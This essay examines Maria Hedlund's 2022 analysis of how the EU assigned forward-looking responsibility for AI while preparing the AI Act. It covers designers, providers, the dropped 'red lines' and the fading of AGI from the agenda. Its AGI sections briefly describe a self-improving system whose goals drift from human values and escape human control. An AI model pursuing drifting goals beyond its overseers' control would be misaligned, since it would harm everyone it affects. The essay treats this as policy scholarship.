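# Maria Hedlund on who should be responsible for guiding AI in the EU's regulation process

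## Hedlund's question and her concept of forward-looking responsibility

Maria Hedlund, a political scientist at Lund University in Sweden, studies the role of experts in policy-making on new technologies and how compatible their influence is with democracy. According to the university's profile of her, this theme goes back to a 2007 dissertation on expert influence over Swedish law on medical gene technology. From July 2019 to June 2023, she and the philosopher Erik Persson ran a project, funded by the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation, on how different ways of distributing responsibility today would affect the long-term development of AI. Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development* lists the project's three criteria as safety, democracy and the promotion of AI development itself.

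As part of that project, Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, asked who received the task of steering AI in a good direction while the European Union was preparing a law on it. Preparation began in 2016, when the EU's elected assembly, the European Parliament, urged its executive, the European Commission, to propose rules for autonomous machines. In 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a temporary group from industry, academia and civil society, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed a regulation, the later AI Act, on 21 April 2021. Hedlund submitted her article nine days later, and the journal accepted it in March 2022. She therefore analysed how the EU prepared the law, not the final law, which the EU adopted in 2024.

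Hedlund concluded that the EU process treated competition as its primary value, took a technical and short-term perspective, and assigned duties mainly to designers and other technical experts. How far to accept her conclusion depends a good deal on what she means by responsibility.

### Two senses of responsibility

When people ask who is responsible for an accident, they usually mean what Hedlund calls backward-looking responsibility. An agent who has it is answerable, and open to blame or praise, for something that has already happened. It normally falls on those who caused the event, provided that they understood the moral nature of what they did and acted neither under coercion nor in ignorance. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that some future state of affairs comes about, a definition Hedlund takes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. "See to it" describes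 a supervisor's duty, so a hospital director who must see to it that the wards are clean does not have to clean them personally.

The future state of affairs may be the repair of something that has gone wrong, as when someone pays to bring down carbon dioxide emissions, or a good situation still to come, such as AI developing safely and democratically. Hedlund regards remedying harm as partly backward-looking, since it starts from a past event, and ensuring a good future as entirely forward-looking. In practice the two are hard to separate. An engineer who corrects a biased algorithm is both remedying and preventing harm, though the correction does much more for people affected later than for those already harmed. In her conclusion, Hedlund calls the distinction tentative and says it needs more theory.

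She also holds that neither kind of responsibility requires the other. In an example that is not hers, a lifeboat crew must rescue sailors whose ship it did nothing to sink, and the captain who sank the ship remains answerable after losing her command. Hedlund reports, by way of van de Poel, an opposing argument from the political theorist Robert Goodin that an obligation means something only if the agent can be held to account for neglecting it. She replies that an agent can be accountable for other reasons too. That is true, but it shows only that accountability can exist without a prior obligation. It does not quite address Goodin's worry about obligations that nobody can enforce, which deserves a fuller answer in a study of legislation, where a duty may or may not come with a penalty.

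The 2022 article is about obligations and does not use the phrase "accountability gap", but Hedlund had written about such gaps earlier. In *När maskiner fattar beslut* ("When machines make decisions"), Hedlund (2020) asked whether a machine can be responsible for what it does and, if not, whether anyone is responsible for what self-learning machines do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that these machines create a responsibility gap, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can in principle predict what they will do. His example is the toy robot Aibo, which might learn that galloping saves battery on thick carpets and then gallop into a small child. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer see no gap here. They argue that people exercise a form of control when they choose the circumstances in which they set the machine going, knowing that it will act on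 its own. If it is hard to work out who is responsible and to what degree, they consider responsibility blurred among many people rather than absent.

Hedlund presents both positions without firmly choosing between them. She concludes that humans must answer for machines that lack consciousness, but leaves the question of which humans, and in what shares, for another occasion. Others have since added to both sides. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022) describes an autonomous car that hits a pedestrian through bad luck, in an accident that doesn't reflect poorly on anyone's character or judgment. Mälardalen University's *Who is responsible when AI goes wrong* is closer to Köhler and colleagues, and spreads responsibility over designers, companies, regulators and users.

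If Hedlund is right that obligations do not depend on blame, one can require the maker to test the next robot on thick carpets without first settling the dispute over whose fault the fall was.

### Who can carry an obligation

According to Hedlund, an agent with forward-looking responsibility must be a moral agent, meaning someone who is aware of the moral nature of an action and can make moral judgments. The agent also needs some freedom to act, although social practices always limit it, and must be able to bring about the outcome. Hedlund calls this last condition efficacy. It is about causing future outcomes, so it depends on what the agent can cause from now on, and what the agent caused in the past may not matter.

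Machines do not qualify as responsible agents. A program may be autonomous in the engineer's sense of running without human guidance and still only carry out directions that people set up beforehand. Hedlund recounts in the Swedish article that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed in January 2017 that robots should have the status of "electronic persons" so that they could be liable for their actions, but the European Commission did not take the idea further.

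Responsibility is harder to assign to collectives because they do not have intentions or care about outcomes as individuals do, and some philosophers deny that they can be moral agents at all. Hedlund accepts that organised groups such as states, companies and universities can be responsible as single bodies when they have a collective aim, established rules and real procedures for making decisions. Train passengers and loose networks have none of these. Hedlund connects loose networks to the problem of many hands, where many people contribute to an outcome but none of them can reasonably be held responsible for the whole. Her example is a project shared by several contractors. Each is responsible for her own part, but the result combines all the parts and may be more than their sum.

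AI development fits the description well. According to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, hundreds of practitioners may contribute modules to one product. Within a single company the difficulty is manageable, because the company as a whole can bear the obligation. The difficulty returns when one firm builds a model, another adapts it and a third uses it, because no common procedure binds them. Legislators can deal with this only by deciding who must do what, and they need grounds for that decision.

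### Contribution, benefit and position

Ability helps narrow down who should be responsible, but several agents will usually have it. Hedlund mentions equality, desert and connectedness among the grounds other writers have proposed for choosing between them, then picks three principles that she thinks suit a process involving many technology companies and technical experts.

Under the contribution principle, those who helped cause a bad situation should put it right. In climate policy this is called "polluter pays". Hedlund calls the principle logical from a moral point of view. But it requires each agent's duty to match its actual contribution, and in AI many agents, from single programmers to the largest companies, have contributed directly or indirectly and in different degrees. She was more doubtful in 2020, when she wrote about climate change in the Swedish article. There she thought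 causation was an unworkable basis for distributing responsibility for the future, and wondered whether a duty based on past causation is forward-looking at all or really a kind of retribution. In 2022 she includes contribution as one of her three principles and does not return to this doubt.

Under the benefit principle, those who gain from something are responsible for its bad effects and may, for instance, have to pay to reduce them, because it is morally wrong to keep the gains and leave the damage to others. Applying the principle requires estimating the gains, which is difficult even for the past and harder for a technology whose future nobody can foresee.

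Under the position principle, those with the power, knowledge or resources to act should do so, whatever their past role. The rationale is efficiency and the seriousness and urgency of the problem. The principle's weakness is legitimacy, since it is unclear why an agent should carry a burden for something it neither caused nor profited from. Hedlund finds two replies in the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. One is that agents contribute to outcomes by taking part in the social structures that make them possible, and the other is an appeal to solidarity. The first reply implicitly brings back contribution as a basis for responsibility. Hedlund concludes that position is potentially the most controversial of her principles and arguably the most efficient. She also worries that in AI, where a few big companies dominate the market, giving duties to the powerful may give them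 more power.

If responsibility would place too great a burden on the most capable agent, it can be justifiable to turn to another who is capable enough. Responsibility as virtue is a settled willingness to take on responsibility, as distinct from fulfilling an assigned duty. It concerns a person's character and grows through practice. Hedlund says it cannot serve as a principle of distribution, since nobody can allocate willingness, but she hopes it will affect how people carry out their duties.

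### The principles at work: a recruitment program

In a hypothetical case, a program that sorts job applications ranks women below equally qualified men. A developer trained it on an employer's past hiring decisions, another company sells it, the employer uses it, and the legislator has made no rule about testing. The example is not Hedlund's, but in the 2020 article she mentions recruitment programs that learn from earlier hirings and notes that discriminatory recruitment is serious.

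The developer is the most obvious contributor, because it chose the training data and did not compare the rankings of men and women. But the employer also contributed, because its records already contained the skew and it put the program to use. The seller contributed if it advertised the product as neutral. The legislator contributed only by omission, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to forbid something counts as causing it. Dividing the duty fairly would require finding out how much of the skew came from the data and how much from the design.

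Judging by benefit puts more responsibility on the seller, who collects licence fees, and the employer, who saves many hours of reading. The developer earns something and the legislator gains almost nothing. Some men also benefited, because they got interviews that should have gone to women, but it would be strange to make them repair the software. The principle evidently needs a further condition, perhaps that the agent knew of the gain or sought it, and Hedlund does not supply one.

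Who is responsible because of their position depends largely on how one describes the goal. If the goal is to stop this program from ranking women lower, the developer can retrain it, and the employer can switch it off the same afternoon. If the goal is to protect all applicants from such programs, the seller can withdraw this one from its own customers, but only the legislator can set a rule for the whole market.

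Hedlund concludes that in AI all her principles often point to technical experts. The recruitment case supports this at least partly for contribution, and also for position when the goal is narrow. But under benefit the duty falls on the seller and the employer, and under position it falls on the legislator when the goal is broad. Cost could shift the duty again. If the developer is a three-person firm that a full audit would ruin, the employer might have to arrange the audit, even though it knows less about the software. A programmer who compares the rankings by sex before anyone tells her to shows responsibility as a virtue.

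Hedlund insists that assigning responsibility is a political act, because whoever gets the duty also gets some influence. The duty does constrain its holder. Designers who must keep their data and processes traceable will lose time over it, especially while the tools for doing so are poor. But a developer told to make a ranking of job applicants fair will in practice decide whether fairness means equal shares of interviews for women and men or equal scores for equal qualifications, a question on which the public might have views. Hedlund argues that assigning responsibility therefore needs a justification, which has to be understood in its context. In the EU process, that context included a norm, apparently taken as given, that innovation and competition come first.

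### Sixteen documents and one reader

To find out how the EU distributed responsibility, Hedlund read 16 public documents: seven from the Commission, five from the Parliament, three from the High-Level Expert Group and one from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a permanent advisory body. The earliest dates from May 2016, and the Commission's proposal of April 2021 is among the last. She skimmed the documents for relevant passages, then reread those for what they imply about who must do what. The subjects included autonomous vehicles, algorithmic bias and robot laws. She selected three issues to match three parts of her concept. Ethics by design, the building of ethical norms into AI systems, represents remedying harm; artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, represents preventing it; and competition represents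 the norms that surround the whole allocation of responsibility.

Hedlund chose the issues for their fit with her concept, which is a sensible way to learn whether the concept helps explain the documents but a weaker way to learn what mattered most in them. She worked alone and reports neither a second reader nor a count of passages, so when she calls a kind of formulation frequent, readers can't tell how frequent it is. The documents also differ in weight, with a 2017 Commission blog post and a 2021 Parliament press release in the same table as a draft law. Because she used no interviews or minutes, her explanations of why an issue faded are conjectures, and she mostly words them that way. She also had some involvement in the process herself, as Lund University lists her as a co-author of a 2021 consultation response on the Commission's proposal.

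The choice of documents raises a larger problem. Hedlund says that she covered the main ones pertinent to forward-looking responsibility. She explains that she left out an expert report on automated vehicles because the EU handled it in a separate process, though she notes that the report discusses forward-looking responsibility explicitly. She does not explain other omissions. The Commission had asked the High-Level Expert Group on AI for both ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Her table includes the draft and final guidelines but not the group's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published on 26 June 2019. This omission is awkward because Hedlund finds that duties go mainly to technical experts, while the group expected EU institutions and member states to play a key role in carrying out its 33 recommendations.

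Hedlund's table also omits the Parliament's three resolutions of 20 October 2020, on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property (*EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*). In the ethics resolution, which passed by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions, the Parliament called on the Commission to propose legal obligations for the development, deployment and use of AI (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020). The only Parliament texts in the table later than 2017 are the decision to set up a special committee on AI, whose task she describes as analysing the effect of AI on the EU economy, and the press release, which is about boosting competitiveness. Her evidence on the Parliament in the last year before the proposal therefore comes from texts about the economy.

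## Who was given which duties, 2016 to 2021

The EU's work on AI began with robots and the question of who should pay when they cause damage. According to Mańko's *New laws needed for robots* (2017), a working group of the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 to discuss it. Mady Delvaux, the committee's rapporteur, put forward the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* on 31 May 2016, and the full Parliament passed a resolution on 16 February 2017.

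In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament spread duties widely. It asked the Commission to propose a directive on liability and to consider an EU agency for robotics, staffed by regulators and outside technical and ethical experts. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as car owners do, and a fund would compensate victims where no insurance existed. Engineers would get a voluntary code of conduct. Under a model licence, designers should build in kill switches, keep a robot's decisions traceable and get a research ethics committee's approval before testing a robot in real surroundings. A licence for users would forbid them to turn a robot into a weapon.

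The best-known item is the "electronic person", a legal status under which the most sophisticated robots would, in the long run, be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament asked the Commission to explore this as the last of six options in a future impact assessment. A few paragraphs earlier, the Parliament had stated that responsibility must lie with a human, at least for the present, and that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Out-Law News reported that a study for the Legal Affairs Committee had already called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

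EU Reporter explained that the Commission did not have to follow the Parliament but had to give reasons if it refused. According to *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, the Commission never put electronic persons on its agenda because nobody could say which rights and duties a robot would have or how they would work. This omission mattered little for forward-looking responsibility, because an electronic person would have settled who pays after an accident but not who had to prevent it.

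### From the Commission's reply to the draft law

The Commission first responded in a speech at a seminar in the Parliament, *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), in which the speaker welcomed the committee's report as timely. Early that year, the Commission also announced that it had begun work on regulation. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the EU's permanent ethics advisers, called for a coordinated and balanced approach to regulating AI as a matter of great urgency, thus addressing public authorities first. A month later the Commission published a Communication on AI. According to *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, its priorities included boosting industrial capacity and modernising education and social protection, which are also tasks for governments.

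The High-Level Expert Group addressed its ethics guidelines to the people who build and use AI. It published a draft on 18 December 2018, took comments from stakeholders and issued the final version on 8 April 2019. The final version has seven voluntary requirements for trustworthy AI. For example, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they build it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a decisive impact on their lives.

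In the White Paper of 19 February 2020, the Commission turned to binding duties and proposed giving each one to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. Its proposal of 21 April 2021 gave most duties for high-risk systems to the provider, the company or public body that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. Over five years, the emphasis had moved from compensating damage to preventing it, and the agency and the licences for users had been dropped.

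### The expert group and the red lines

Companies were the largest bloc in the group that wrote the guidelines, though published counts of its members differ. In its call for applications, the European Commission planned for up to 30 members and said their texts would not bind it. It then appointed 52, according to its register of expert groups, as reproduced in the EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26, half the group, with the lobbying associations. They found only four experts in ethics.

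Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, later gave the Commission's own breakdown in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022). By his count, the group ended with 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Some members had left, and the Commission had filled places from a reserve list. Breton did not explain how he classified trade associations, which may account for part of the difference. Hedlund writes of a "dominance" of the AI industry. That is fair if it means the largest bloc, but by Breton's figures industry had 46 per cent of the seats, short of a majority.

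Most of what is known about how the companies used their seats comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version, which instead describes "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document.

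In his commentary, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* excerpts, Metzinger calls the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague. He rejects the notion of trustworthy AI, since only humans can be trustworthy, and he suspects companies of "ethics washing", which means keeping up an ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws. Still, he describes the guidelines as a compromise he is not proud of but "the best in the world on the subject". He wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

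Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, supports his main point. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had played down the risks, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope. Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure that the words "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In the Commission's 2022 answer, Breton addressed only the group's composition, not the red lines. He said there were so many companies because the group's task was broad, covering investment as well as ethics, and called for firms of different sizes and sectors. Readers can confirm that the words are missing from the final text, but the account of who removed them, and why, comes from two members who lost the argument.

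The companies' success was also limited to a voluntary document. Metzinger had thought that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines, and in April 2021 that Commission proposed to treat social scoring by governments as an unacceptable risk. Designers cannot adjust the duty that such a ban imposes, which fits poorly with the view that the EU left ethics to technical experts. But somebody still had to decide what ethical behaviour meant in practice for the many systems that the Commission did not want to ban.

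### Ethics by design

In 2017 the Parliament concluded that laws like those of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbid robots to harm people, must be directed at designers, producers and operators because nobody can convert them into machine code. The High-Level Expert Group was more hopeful about programming machines to be ethical. Its guidelines include ethics by design, which builds norms into a system's algorithms and architecture and so also leaves much of the work to designers.

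Hedlund starts from the fact that an algorithm's instructions determine how it completes a task and under which conditions, so whoever changes the instructions changes what the system does. The design stage therefore shapes all later use. Designers have the knowledge to act at that stage, and by the position principle they should bear the duty. But they cannot carry out a duty to build in ethical norms until someone has chosen the norms. People differ over values, and even principles that everyone accepts can conflict in a particular case. If nobody else settles these questions, the designers will, and they will gain influence at the expense of the general public.

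Klöver and Fanta note that developers can make an algorithm's reasoning easier to follow, though with some loss of accuracy. When a bank assesses loan applications, a more accurate model might help it turn away fewer people who would have repaid, while a more transparent one lets rejected applicants see why and contest the decision. The expert group wanted explanations for decisions of this weight, but it remained unclear how developers were to provide them while researchers were still looking for an acceptable solution. A design team has to balance accuracy and transparency before the product ships, and applicants will probably never know the team made this choice.

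Hedlund sees this as a problem of democracy, because AI enters nearly every part of people's lives and the public should take part in deliberation about the values that guide it. She doesn't expect agreement, since consensus on values is hard to reach even in one town and harder for a technology with global reach. Consensus may not be worth aiming for if morality inherently involves a plurality of values. That makes the question of procedure more pressing, but she does not propose a procedure.

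Hedlund considers a good objection from studies of technology and society, that technology is never neutral and engineers always make decisions that affect users, whether or not anyone calls those decisions ethical. The bank's programmers would have traded accuracy against transparency in any case, and ethics by design might at least bring that choice into the open. The objection is right that designers had this influence before the EU guidelines gave them any duties. But making the values explicit doesn't inform the public if the team records its reasons in a file that only the company reads.

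Citizens could comment on texts that others had written, either by responding to the consultations on the draft guidelines and the White Paper or by joining the European AI Alliance, an online forum for stakeholders that the expert group steered. The Parliament's 2017 resolution had gone somewhat further, at least on paper, by calling for a structured public dialogue and asking designers to evaluate benefits and risks together with potential users. Hedlund says little about how the public takes part through elected representatives. The Parliament and the national governments had not yet voted on the proposal when she submitted her article.

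If designers are to have this influence, it matters who they are. Hedlund cites a 2021 global survey in which almost 92 per cent of software developers were men, and figures that put the share of men among AI professors at about 80 per cent. She adds that women tend to focus on different things than men, so some perspectives may be lost. That generalisation is disputable, but her argument does not need it, because any narrow group is likely to overlook problems its members never meet. She also mentions imbalances in geography and ethnicity. The expert group was more balanced by gender, with 30 men and 22 women when the Commission appointed it, according to AlgorithmWatch, one of its member organisations. The group's guidelines recommend diverse development teams.

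Where designers work matters at least as much. Hedlund again worries about giving dominant companies more power, which she thinks may be a reason not to use position to justify the duty. The duty is also expensive in the short run because it involves monitoring products after their sale, though a company may recover some of the cost if audits improve its reputation. Large firms can afford this more easily than small ones, so the costs as well as the influence may favour firms that are already ahead.

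Even with perfect ethics by design, a system could serve an oppressive purpose or an unethical business model. Hedlund grants that the Commission wanted AI to do no harm to society or the environment, but she finds that its measures mainly targeted the technical systems themselves. This finding is the best support for her view that the EU's perspective was technical. The guidelines are a partial exception, since they also recommend non-technical means, including regulation.

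### From "best placed" to a fixed list

Hedlund finds her clearest evidence in the White Paper, where the Commission wrote that each obligation should go to the actor or actors "best placed" to address the risk. This wording is almost identical to that of the position principle. She cites the Commission's example of developers, who are best placed to deal with risks that arise during development.

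Hedlund omits the second half of the Commission's example, which Mattis Jacobs and Judith Simon quote in a paper that appeared three months after hers. The University of Hamburg announced their paper in *Assigning Obligations in AI Regulation* (2022). In the omitted half, the Commission says that developers may have less control over risks once a system is in use, and that in that case the duty should fall on the deployer, who uses the system professionally. A deployer may be a hospital or an employer with no technical expertise. The "best placed" rule therefore points to technical experts for only part of a system's life, and Hedlund's conclusion about them is too broad as a reading of the White Paper. The Commission also kept the rule separate from civil liability, so the party best placed to prevent harm would not necessarily be the one to pay for it. Hedlund draws much the same distinction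 between responsibility for the future and for the past.

In its 2021 proposal the Commission named the duty-holders in advance, whereas it had earlier asked who was best placed in each case. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to market it or start using it under their own name, even free of charge. For high-risk systems the provider must govern the training data, draw up technical documentation, run a quality management system, have the system assessed for conformity with the rules and monitor it after sale. The professional user, whom the adopted law calls the deployer, has far fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the system operates and, where it controls the input data, make sure that they are relevant. Public authorities also have a role, and *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* describes roles at national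 and EU level as well as within companies.

Jacobs and Simon ask whether the change was justified, since the Commission did not explain it. Their main objection to the older rule is that often no single party is "best placed". Suppose a system treats one group unfairly because of skewed training data. Those who prepare the data can correct or replace it. Those who build the model can add an opposite bias to cancel it out. The user can restrict the system to tasks where the skew does no harm, or correct for it when reading the results. A regulator who knows the cause still cannot tell from it which of them should act, and each has an excuse to wait for the others.

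A model builder can offset a skew in the data only if the people who hold the data disclose it, and they may have commercial or legal reasons not to. Who is best placed to act therefore also depends on what the parties have told each other, which an authority would have to investigate case by case. Jacobs and Simon conclude that the change was appropriate because a fixed list ensures there is always someone to hold to the duty, although the provider must still find out who can solve the problem and secure their cooperation.

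The fixed list no longer uses the "best placed" rule to choose the duty-holder. A company that orders a system from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is the provider, even if nobody on its staff can program. Being best placed is also no longer the only ground for the duty. The provider contributes to the risk by putting the product into circulation and usually profits from it, so the contribution and benefit principles support the choice as well. Hedlund presents the proposal's provider duties as though they continued the White Paper's rule, and does not mention the change.

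Hedlund's concept still fits the proposal rather well. It gives the responsible agent a supervisor's duty, and the proposal similarly requires a provider to make sure that others have handled the data properly. But the provider may not meet her condition of efficacy, the ability to bring the outcome about. For example, a small firm might sell a hospital a tool that uses a large supplier's language model to find risk factors in patients' records. Data protection rules may keep the firm from seeing those records, and the supplier may refuse to disclose how it trained the model. To fulfil its duty, the firm would then depend on two organisations that it cannot command.

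The Commission foresaw some of these difficulties. Under Article 28 of the proposal, a user, importer or distributor who changes a high-risk system's intended purpose or substantially modifies the system becomes the provider and takes over the duties. This brings back some of the uncertainty that the fixed list was meant to remove. Jacobs and Simon give the example of a general language system in health care. It is unclear whether fitting the system into a medical product changes its purpose or merely uses it as intended, so it is also unclear who bears nearly all the obligations.

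The change also affects how Hedlund's warning about influence applies. Under the proposal, an organisation has the legal duty, and its managers decide how much accuracy to give up for transparency or how much testing to pay for. The programmers advise them and do the work. Her concern about where designers work therefore fits the proposal better than her concern about technical experts as a profession. A large company that supplies models to many smaller providers may keep its influence over values while the smaller firms have the legal duties.

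Neither approach assigns anyone a duty to prevent certain harms. Jacobs and Simon mention political polarisation through social networks and the loss of solidarity if health insurers use AI to treat each customer differently. These effects build up from many systems, each of which may meet every requirement, and no single provider can prevent them. The position principle would assign the duty to prevent them to legislators and public authorities, who can act on all the systems at once.

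## How AGI dropped out and competition set the terms, 2016 to 2021

No one received a duty to prevent harm from AGI either. The High-Level Expert Group raised AGI in its draft guidelines of December 2018, but the subject had disappeared by the time of the Commission's proposal in April 2021. Hedlund finds this somewhat remarkable, because preventing future harm is a central part of forward-looking responsibility.

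### From "speculative" to absent

The Commission had declined to take up AGI before the expert group existed. According to Hedlund, its February 2017 reply to the Parliament's robotics report left out "speculative" issues because the Commission wanted to deal with concrete, present problems. The Commission also warned against unrealistic expectations of the technology.

Several member states took a similar line at a workshop that the Commission reported on in January 2018. They wanted to discuss realistic scenarios and thought that debates about dystopian applications such as killer robots were hindering useful development. Hedlund treats this as evidence about AGI, but a killer robot can be a narrow system, such as a missile that selects its own target. Later that year the expert group wrote that countries and companies were already developing such weapons. The governments' remark shows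 a general impatience with alarming subjects and is weak evidence of how they viewed AGI.

The Parliament was less reluctant, at least outside its legislative work. Its committee for assessing science and technology held a seminar in October 2017 and published a report, *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, in March 2018. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote one of its four chapters and reviewed the others on his blog. In his chapter, he argued that the wrong kind of AI breakthrough might threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Peter Bentley had told the seminar that it was irrational even to conceive that superhuman AI would emerge. He argued, among other things, that developers must test an advanced system on all likely combinations of inputs, and that a system with 100 inputs that can each take ten values has 10<sup>100</sup> of them. Häggström replied that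 all engineers make do with partial testing, and that surveys show AI experts are divided about the danger. The report is not among the 16 documents Hedlund read. Her statement that AGI "never really was an issue" is therefore true of the Commission's preparation of the law but not of everything the Parliament did.

Among the documents Hedlund examines, the High-Level Expert Group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) was the first to mention AGI. In the main text, the group listed "potential longer-term concerns" alongside citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. It conceded that these concerns were speculative and perhaps very improbable, but said the harm could in some instances be very high. Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and an AGI that keeps improving itself without supervision. The group recommended keeping such areas under consideration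 and investing in reducing the uncertainty about them.

The members explained their examples in footnotes. A conscious system might suffer and have rights. A machine that acted on its own moral judgments would make it harder to keep responsibility with humans. A self-improving AGI's goals might stop matching human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that the goals survived repeated rounds of improvement. Hedlund quotes the words about human responsibility as though they also covered AGI, and she finds no explicit allusion to machines taking over. The footnote on AGI comes closer to that scenario than the words she quotes, so the draft supports her case better than she realised.

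The subject moved from page 12 of the draft to page 35 of the final guidelines of April 2019. Concerns that one could "identify" in the draft became, in the final version as Hedlund quotes it, concerns that one can hypothesise. The group itself had given AGI as an example in the draft, but the final version said that "some" considered AGI or superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond the human level) to be examples, while "many others" believed them unrealistic. It kept the advice to keep the concerns under consideration.

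The Commission then left AGI out of the White Paper, which tied high-risk AI to significant risks for safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights, and gave recruitment and remote biometric identification among its examples. In the 2021 proposal, the Commission confined itself to situations of concern that it could reasonably anticipate "in the near future", yet it called the proposal's definition of AI "future-proof". It meant that the law could keep up with the technology, because the Commission could amend the annexed list of AI techniques and add high-risk uses without a new law. Such updates work once a new harm has become visible, but they are of little use against a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, which is the case that worries Hedlund.

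### Does an improbable disaster create a duty?

Hedlund argues that decision-makers are morally obliged to consider AGI, even if it is extremely unlikely, because the stakes are so high. She does not quantify the stakes, but a hypothetical example shows their size. If AGI had a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, and no government would ignore a disease with that expected toll.

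Nobody can supply the probability. The expert group called it perhaps very low, but in the same passage mentioned "black swans", rare events whose probability science cannot compute. Hedlund's case therefore has to rest on precaution, the idea that one should guard against grave harm before knowing how likely it is. She strengthens it by arguing that people must solve the problem of aligning AI with human values before AGI exists, so a legislator who waits for certainty may wait too long. This point about timing does not require multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss, and it seems the stronger part of her argument.

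A danger belongs on the agenda only if it has a plausible mechanism and something useful can be done about it. Otherwise the same reasoning would oblige governments to prepare for every catastrophe anyone can imagine. The draft's footnote on self-improvement supplies a mechanism. The second requirement is harder to meet, because under Hedlund's own condition of efficacy, nobody can have a duty to make AGI safe if nobody knows how to control it. Someone could still have a duty to find out how, which is roughly what the expert group proposed when it asked for investment in reducing the uncertainty.

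Political attention is limited too. Hedlund notes that elected representatives favour issues they can influence during their terms of office, and she compares the neglect of AGI with the late recognition of climate change. Short terms explain the neglect but don't justify it. A better justification is that biased algorithms and breaches of privacy were already harming identifiable people in 2021, and work on AGI would have left less time to help them.

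The choice between present and future harm is less stark than this suggests. Hedlund draws on work by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, who use the term "transformative AI" for technology that could change most of society in practically irreversible ways without being generally intelligent. Machines that understand language, combined with powerful decision-making systems, might replace most current jobs. AI surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent. The Commission proposed rules on remote biometric identification, so in that area at least it addressed a present harm that could also have very long-lasting effects.

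### Who would be responsible for AGI

Under nearly all of Hedlund's principles, responsibility falls on computer scientists and other developers. They have the knowledge to make a difference, which the position principle requires. They built the technology that caused the worry, and perhaps they would also profit from AGI if they succeeded in building it. The contribution principle fits less well than she acknowledges, because developers in 2021 might have been adding to a risk, but there was no bad situation to put right.

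Hedlund thinks that regulating threats to humanity's existence is a task for policy-makers and should not be left to developers. Technical skill may not be enough, because it is uncertain whether humans could control AGI at all. Policy-makers could ban the development of AGI or fund research on making it safe, but she doubts that either would suffice. Authorities would find it hard to check whether everyone obeyed a ban, and developers who received no safety funding could go ahead without any concern for safety. She therefore wants to combine regulation with responsibility as virtue, so that developers are willing to act for the common good.

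Virtue has the same gap. A developer who would defy a ban is unlikely to develop a sense of responsibility because others recommend it, and with AGI one such developer might be enough. Virtue would help more with developers who obey the rules but could overlook a danger that no rule describes.

Hedlund also does not discuss measures between a ban and a subsidy. A law could, for instance, require a research ethics committee to approve the training of very capable systems in advance, extending an idea from the Parliament in 2017. The checks in the Commission's proposal come before a product reaches the market, which would be too late if the system were already dangerous in the laboratory.

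### Who pushed the subject out

Hedlund first writes that political considerations may have played a role in the gradual disappearance of AGI, and that it is "not improbable" that companies preferred to discuss the technologies they were working on. She is firmer in her conclusion, where she attributes the disappearance primarily to political actors.

This is plausible for the White Paper and the proposal, because the Commission wrote both and had made its view of speculative issues known in 2017. But the rewording between December 2018 and April 2019 happened inside the expert group, and it may have had a simpler cause. The members admitted in the draft that the passage on longer-term concerns had been "highly controversial" among them, that they had not reached agreement, and that they wanted the public's views. A divided group could easily have arrived at "some" and "many others" without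 pressure from any government.

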